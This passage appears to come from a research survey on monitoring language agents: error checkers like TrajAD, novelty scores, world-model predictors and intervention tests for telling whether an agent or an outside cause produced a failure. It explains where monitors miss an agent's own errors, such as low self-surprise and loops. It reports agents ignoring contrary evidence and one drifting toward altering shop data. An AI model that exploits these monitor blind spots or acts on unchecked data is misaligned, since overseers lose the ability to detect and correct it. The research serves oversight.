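FIPER and FAIL-Detect are fitted to one robot policy on one task, and Sentinel's consistency check needs successful runs of the policy it monitors. Language agents do too many different things for this to be practical in every case. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, instead trained a general checker to find errors in agents' runs. Its input is the task and the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. It outputs whether the run is normal and, if not, the number of the first wrong step, so that the agent can return to the step before it and try again.

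The errors in its training data are artificial. Liu and colleagues started with successful expert runs on 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. They built the faulty runs as follows:

1. They choose a step, preferably near the middle of the run.
2. They insert an error there, such as a false inference, a wrong tool or an unnecessary loop. In other cases, they remove a tool that the task requires, or add a message that the task is complete.
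3. A strong language model writes the rest of the run, with instructions to stay consistent with the error.
4. The inserted step becomes the correct answer for the checker to find.

Pairing each faulty run with its original gave 63,484 runs, half of them normal. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the labeled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled position in 94.5%. The labels are therefore reliable, but this agreement doesn't show whether the errors resemble those that agents make.

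TrajAD's faulty runs clearly differ from real ones because the model that completes them has to continue down the wrong path, while real agents often notice a mistake and repair it. These runs therefore give a checker little training in telling a lasting error from one that the agent is about to fix. Some of the inserted errors, such as unnecessary loops, don't stop the agent from completing the task. TrajAD therefore looks for errors already made and doesn't predict whether the run will fail.

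The checker could also learn to spot a change in style instead of the error. In a faulty run, a language model writes everything after the inserted error, whereas a normal run is an expert run throughout. To test whether the checker does this, researchers could have the same model complete some expert runs from a correct step. If the checker flagged those runs as well, it would be relying on style.

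Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this data. They report that it detected and located errors better than general-purpose models that were only prompted. They tested it on a held-out 10% of the runs from each task, so the test runs come from the same 13 tasks as the training runs and contain errors produced in the same way. Good results on these runs are weak evidence that the model would work on an unfamiliar agent, whose errors may differ in kind and build up gradually over several steps.

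Even with realistic training data, a checker that reads only the record would have difficulty detecting errors that no reply contradicts, such as the coding agent's guessed address. It might detect that the address appears in no file the agent has read, but it couldn't verify the address without opening the database or running independent tests.

ReCoF, which Duan and colleagues trained on ReInBench, instead predicts whether the agent will repair an error without help. That prediction is arguably more useful for deciding when to step in than knowing that an error has occurred, because interrupting an agent that is about to correct itself wastes time. ReCoF's training data is also more suitable than TrajAD's for studying drift, because it contains natural errors. But ReInBench covers only four models, whose repair rates differed a lot, so ReCoF might be badly calibrated for a new model.

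False alarms can also do harm when the monitor responds by rolling the agent back, as TrajAD does. An unnecessary rollback discards correct work, gives the agent another chance to make a mistake, and may lead it to send an email or make a payment twice.

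## Whether a detector can tell who caused the novelty

A coding agent tries to open a settings file and gets the reply "file not found". The agent may have deleted the file itself ten steps earlier, or a colleague may have deleted it. If the reply is identical in both cases, a detector that scores only the reply must give both the same score, no matter how sensitive it is or how much data it was trained on.

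Bayes' rule shows what is left to go on. For an input x,

P(agent | x) / P(colleague | x) = [P(x | agent) / P(x | colleague)] · [P(agent) / P(colleague)]

If both causes produce x equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after seeing x are the same as before. Only base rates can then favour one cause. If agents delete 90% of the files that go missing, a detector that attributes every missing file to the agent is right 90% of the time, but wrong whenever a colleague deleted the file. To do better, it needs information besides x that differs between the two cases.

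### Scoring the reply given the action

A detector can use the agent's record to tell whether the agent caused a file to go missing, because the record shows any delete command the agent issued. Suppose that the reply "file not found" has a probability of 0.98 if the agent deleted the file earlier in the run and 0.001 if it didn't. The reply's surprise, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.02 nats after the agent's own delete command and 6.9 nats without one. If the agent deletes the file in 5% of runs, the reply has an overall probability of about 5%, so a detector that ignores the record assigns it a surprise of 3.0 nats in both cases.

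The formula for the probability of a trajectory extends this to a whole run. Its logarithm splits into separate terms:

−ln P(τ) = −ln w(x) − ln p₀(o₀ | x) − Σ ln π(aₜ | hₜ) − Σ ln E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

If π is the policy behind the training data, the sum over π grows when the agent acts differently from that policy. The sum over E grows when the environment responds in a way that is unlikely under its known rules. A single novelty score for the run adds the two sums and hides this distinction. Keeping them separate suggests the following diagnoses, which come from the formula rather than an experiment.

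| | Replies as expected | Surprising replies |
|---|---|---|
| Actions typical of the training data | Ordinary run | Probably an outside change |
| Actions unusual for the training data | Probably self-induced shift | Both, or a poor prediction of the replies |

A new kind of task can also require unusual actions, so a detector would have to rule out a new task before attributing the novelty to the agent.

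The E terms require a model that predicts the environment's replies. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes language world models, which predict the next reply from a description of the environment, the history and the agent's action. They are meant for simulation, but a detector could compare their predictions with the real replies.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, do something similar for agents in games and simulated control tasks. Their world model estimates the current state from the history, which includes past actions, and the latest image. They then repeat the estimate with only the history, only the image, or neither, and measure how far each result is from the full estimate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The detector raises an alarm when

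D(history) + D(image) > D(neither)

For example, if lava appears in a familiar maze, the history no longer predicts the image and D(history) jumps. The rule needs no hand-set threshold.

In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured what the history adds for a language agent. They used Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks for an online shop. When the agent looked up an order, they either kept the true reply or replaced it with an error message, a reply with the wrong order status, or a reply with a payment identifier that wasn't the customer's. They calculated the average surprise per token twice, first given only the tool's expected format and then given the full history.

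The error message was more surprising than the true reply in all 53 cases, even when surprise was calculated from the format alone. The wrong payment identifier had a normal format, but the history revealed it in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier had appeared earlier, and in none of the six where it hadn't. The wrong order status usually went undetected, because the contradiction had to be inferred from the customer's description or the shop's policy. So the history helps mainly when it explicitly contains the conflicting fact. All these faults came from outside the agent, so the experiment doesn't test whether a score can separate the agent's errors from other causes.

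*From Prediction to Self* (2026) provides slight evidence that a predictor can learn, without labels, which changes in its input its own actions caused. A small neural network's actions changed one of its four input channels. After the researchers disconnected the actions, the network's predictions recovered to 74.8% of their earlier accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a network whose channel had contained matching random noise. However, the test is indirect and the system is very simple.

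### When surprise points to the wrong cause

An agent can delete a file without issuing a delete command, for example by running a test script that clears a temporary folder. Unless the predictor accounts for what the script does, it won't predict the deletion, and the detector will attribute it to an outside cause. Delayed effects cause the same problem. If the agent schedules a cleanup job that runs hours later, the command may no longer be in the summarized record when the file disappears.

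Sometimes the record of an agent's actions is false. If a delete command reports success but does nothing, the file will unexpectedly still be there, even though nobody else has touched it. Pakhomov and colleagues created this kind of mismatch with their false receipts in AppWorld. They note that earlier agent researchers had already studied how to diagnose actions missing from the record.

A log may also record the agent's commands instead of the actions that were carried out. Mittag and colleagues simulated a spacecraft whose engine control stuck. The main log kept the agent's commands, and a separate field held the actions the spacecraft carried out. The spacecraft's movement was surprising given the command but normal given the action. Comparing the command with the action would locate the fault in the engine control, but many systems store only one of them.

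Other actors make attribution even harder. If two agents share an account, one agent's command may be logged as the other's. People may also react to what the agent did, as when an administrator locks a configuration file after too many restarts by the agent. The lock would be surprising given the agent's last command, so a detector would classify it as external even though the agent provoked it.

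The prediction model can also be off distribution. After several mistakes, the agent may reach a state that was rare in the predictor's training data. Even an ordinary reply could then be surprising, so a shift the agent caused would look like an outside change. Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelty as a permanent change in the environment's observations or transition rules, which excludes cases where the agent has only reached an unfamiliar state. But their alarm rule doesn't distinguish such a change from a state the world model has learned poorly.

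Comparing several separately trained predictors would provide a partial check on what caused the novelty. If they disagree, their training data probably covered little of the situation, but if they agree and are all wrong, an outside change is more likely. Mittag and colleagues used disagreement as one of their eight detectors and warn against treating it as a calibrated probability. They didn't test whether it can identify causes. Predictors trained on the same data could also agree because they share its gaps.

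### Low surprise for the agent's own text

A convenient novelty score for a language agent is the surprise of its text under its own model, which the software can calculate while generating the text. This puts the agent's own policy in the formula in place of the policy behind the training data. If a process q writes the text and the model π scores it, the average surprise is

H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

where H(q) is the entropy of the text and the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and π. When the agent scores its own text, q and π are the same, so the second term is zero. The agent's guess at a database address therefore adds no surprise beyond the normal variation in its output, whether the guess is right or wrong.

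*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) compared the model's perplexity on its own text and on text by others. On texts based on CNN news articles, the model's version had lower perplexity than the human version in 80% of pairs, but on XSum, another news data set, it did in only 54%. When the comparison was with text by Llama 2 13B, a related model, its CNN text had lower perplexity in 46% of pairs. Low perplexity therefore doesn't reliably identify the author. Perplexity also had almost no relationship with the model's judgement of whether it had written a text.

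The evidence is more direct for loops. The self-reinforcing repetition that *Learning to Break the Loop* studied also occurs in text a model generates itself. If the probability of a failing command rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 as the agent repeats it, the command's surprise falls from 2.3 to 0.7 to 0.1 nats. A detector that flags high surprise would be less likely to raise an alarm as the loop continued.

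*TIDE* (2026) found that agents' actions had very low entropy on steps where the agents were stuck in a loop, and concluded that overconfidence caused most loops. *TRACER* (2026) calls this pattern false confidence, and adds separate measures of repetition and of whether an action fits its result.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a GPT-5.2 agent that had to find young cats in Seattle. The location field already contained "Columbus, OH", and the agent's text was added to it instead of replacing it. The agent submitted the combined text, then kept retyping the location until the environment ended the run at step 16. Each attempt was well formed and the agent stayed confident, so only the history of repeated actions revealed the failure. In the paper's other results, however, the agent's behaviour and confidence each provided information that the other lacked,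 so confidence is still useful.

The start of a loop may be easier to detect. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models used words such as "But" and "Wait" most often just before they began to repeat themselves. Models are typically uncertain about what comes next at these words, so a monitor could look for a burst of uncertainty followed by unusual confidence. The study concerns loops in written reasoning, so it isn't clear that the same warning precedes repeated tool calls.

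Drift can also occur without repetition, as when an agent guesses an address and then sensibly searches for a firewall fault. The claim that the agent's own likelihood misses this kind of drift is still an inference from the formula. Scoring the actions with the policy that produced the training data should work better in principle, because the divergence term would no longer be zero, but it would also flag good actions that this policy rarely took.

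### Asking the agent

An agent has read the whole record, so it might be able to recognise what went wrong without a separate detector. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how often agents notice a faulty tool. Six models worked on 24 tasks with simulated file systems, travel bookings and similar tools, and most runs contained one inserted fault. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of cases. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly.

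Telling two of the models to check every result made no clear difference. Kraishan judged detection by what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. Still, the gap suggests that agents mostly rely on error messages, and a shift caused by their own actions often produces none.

An agent can also notice a problem without identifying its cause. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after researchers had altered its instructions, context or tool outputs, although it had succeeded without the changes. The agent remarked that something might be wrong in only three of these runs, and in none did it suspect that somebody had altered its input. The sample excludes any runs in which the agent caught the problem and succeeded.

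The evidence a detector would need is often available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 68 runs, or 72% of those it examined, contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs, and in 19 others an agent explicitly acknowledged it but continued as before.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with helpful information. They put complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks. In over 90% of attempts on AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. This is weaker evidence of inattention, because an agent might choose not to use a ready-made solution if it considers that cheating.

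### Tests that change one thing

Intervening on a run can provide evidence about the cause of the novelty that the original input lacks. Researchers can start from a snapshot of the run, change the record, the files or the policy separately, and see whether the trouble continues.

| Test | What is held fixed | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a fresh record | The world and the policy | Something in the record contributed |
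| Restore the files to an earlier state | The record and the policy | Changes to the files contributed |
| Let another policy continue | The record and the world | The agent's policy contributed |
| Repeat a command with a known reply in a clean copy | The command and the starting files | The environment's rules changed |

The second test needs care because restoring the files can make the record false, and such mismatches did harm in the AppWorld experiments. Restoring both the files and the record avoids the mismatch, but then the test no longer shows which of them mattered.

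None of these four tests shows who deleted the file. To find out, researchers could return to the start of the run and replay only the agent's commands, with nobody else connected. If the file disappears again, the agent's commands were enough to cause the loss. They could then replay the run with the colleague's commands and without the agent's delete command. If the file disappears in both replays, either cause would have been enough, and the loss can't be attributed to just one of them.

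Replaying fixed commands also avoids much of the randomness in live runs. In Kraishan's experiments, two runs of the same model on the same task, with no inserted fault, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A single live rerun that ends differently is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated safely outside a simulation.

Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021), in *GalilAI*, built an agent that designs its own experiments. Suppose that a robot has learned to lift blocks of different weights and then fails to lift a new one. The block may be heavy, which the robot's training covered, or a motor may be broken, which it didn't. GalilAI works in three steps:

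1. It selects the training environments that most resemble the new one, such as those with heavy blocks.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results divide all these environments, including the new one, into two clearly separate groups.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group by itself, GalilAI concludes that something has changed that never varied in training.

The resulting experiments often made physical sense. One simulated robot learned to fall freely to test gravity, and another used its body as a sail to test for wind. In one set of tests, GalilAI detected every change in how often the robot received sensor readings and raised no false alarms. It was much worse at detecting small changes, such as a 20% difference in a robot's mass.

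GalilAI detects an unfamiliar environment, but it doesn't identify who changed it. A motor that the robot broke itself would give the same result as one that somebody else had damaged. The method also has to run the same experiment in the training environments, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a company's live database.

### Alarms labelled by cause

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, come closest to building a detector that separates drift by who caused it. They study performative prediction, where predictions influence later data, as when approving certain loans attracts more applicants of the same kind. Their method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, it assigns one class to all cases above a certain value and the other class to the rest, then swaps the two after 1,000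 cases.

If the predictions affect who applies, the mix of cases should change in step with the swaps. There is no reason to expect a change from outside to follow that schedule. The method compares how the mix changes while the predictions for a class are correct with how it changes while they are wrong, and raises an alarm if a statistical test finds a difference.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on artificial data and on three real data sets with added feedback. It detected all but the weakest feedback almost perfectly in the data on loans and water quality, but failed on credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It was fairly resistant to outside drift, unless sudden changes came more often than the swaps. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of experiments without feedback, even though the test's nominal false-alarm rate was 1%. ADWIN, an established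 drift detector, was more sensitive when paired with one of the models, but it couldn't distinguish feedback from outside drift.

This method requires the system to deliberately misclassify some cases. A safer method would be for an agent to vary harmless choices at random, such as which of two folders it uses for temporary files, and check whether the problem depends on its choice.

No published study appears to label a language agent's novelty alarms by whether the agent or something outside caused them. To build such a data set, researchers could start pairs of runs from the same frozen state and have the agent delete a file in one run and an outside program delete it in the other. The next reply would be the same in both, so a detector would need other information to tell the runs apart. The data would also need to include side effects and false receipts, because otherwise a detector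 could succeed just by searching for a delete command.

Other research on drift classifies the type of change, not who caused it. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift. Detectors that monitor a model's errors classify every alarm as concept shift, while detectors that monitor only the inputs can never report it. Oda's combined monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs on artificial data. But an agent's own actions and a colleague's unusual request can both change only which inputs occur, so even identifying the type of drift perfectly wouldn't show who caused it.

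The word "endogenous" can be misleading here because two papers use it differently. In *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an endogenous shift is one caused by deploying a model, while an ageing population is exogenous. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a change in how one variable in a causal model affects another. Patients becoming resistant to a drug would count as endogenous in this second sense, even if no AI model contributed to it. Barboza and colleagues also point out that drifts with different causes can look the same in the observed data.

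### Different causes need different responses

If the agent deleted the settings file by mistake, it should restore the file and correct any later work that relied on its absence. If the colleague deleted it, restoring it could undo a deliberate decision, so the agent should ask first. If the record is false, the agent needs to inspect the actual files before doing either. If the predictor is unreliable, the safest response is probably to stop making changes and get help.

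Rolling back works well for an error the agent caused, provided the agent doesn't repeat it, but it can't reverse a rule change made outside the agent. If a new parser release rejects a setting, an agent that returns to a checkpoint will get the same rejection when it tries the setting again. Retraining, by contrast, is a poor response when only the mix of inputs has changed. Oda notes that it wastes labelled data and can make the model's confidence less accurate.

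The agent's response also depended on the form of the fault, and was riskier after a wrong order status than after an error message, which is easier to notice. Xu and colleagues recommend retrying or doing without the missing data after an incomplete reply, and checking an independent source after an inconsistent one. When the error message changed their agent's most likely next action, the new action was to read the order or customer data again in 16 of 28 cases. When the wrong order status changed it, the new action was never to check an independent source, and in 9 of 15 cases it moved towards changing the shop's data. The researchers scored these choices without letting the agent carry them out, so the figures don't show how much damage would have followed.

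An agent can't recover a lost tool by retrying. In Kraishan's tests, only 39.9% of runs in which a tool disappeared ended in the same state as a fault-free run. After a timeout, 59.6% did, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs ended in the same state.

A new plan may also leave the original problem in place. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 34 runs included some response to the problem, usually a retry or a new plan. None completely removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent chose a different action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

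Keeping better logs is often the simplest way to identify the cause. If the agent has its own account and the file system records every deletion, the log can show who removed the settings file without any novelty score. The log should also record which script or scheduled job made the change and who started it, so that investigators can trace delayed deletions to the agent.
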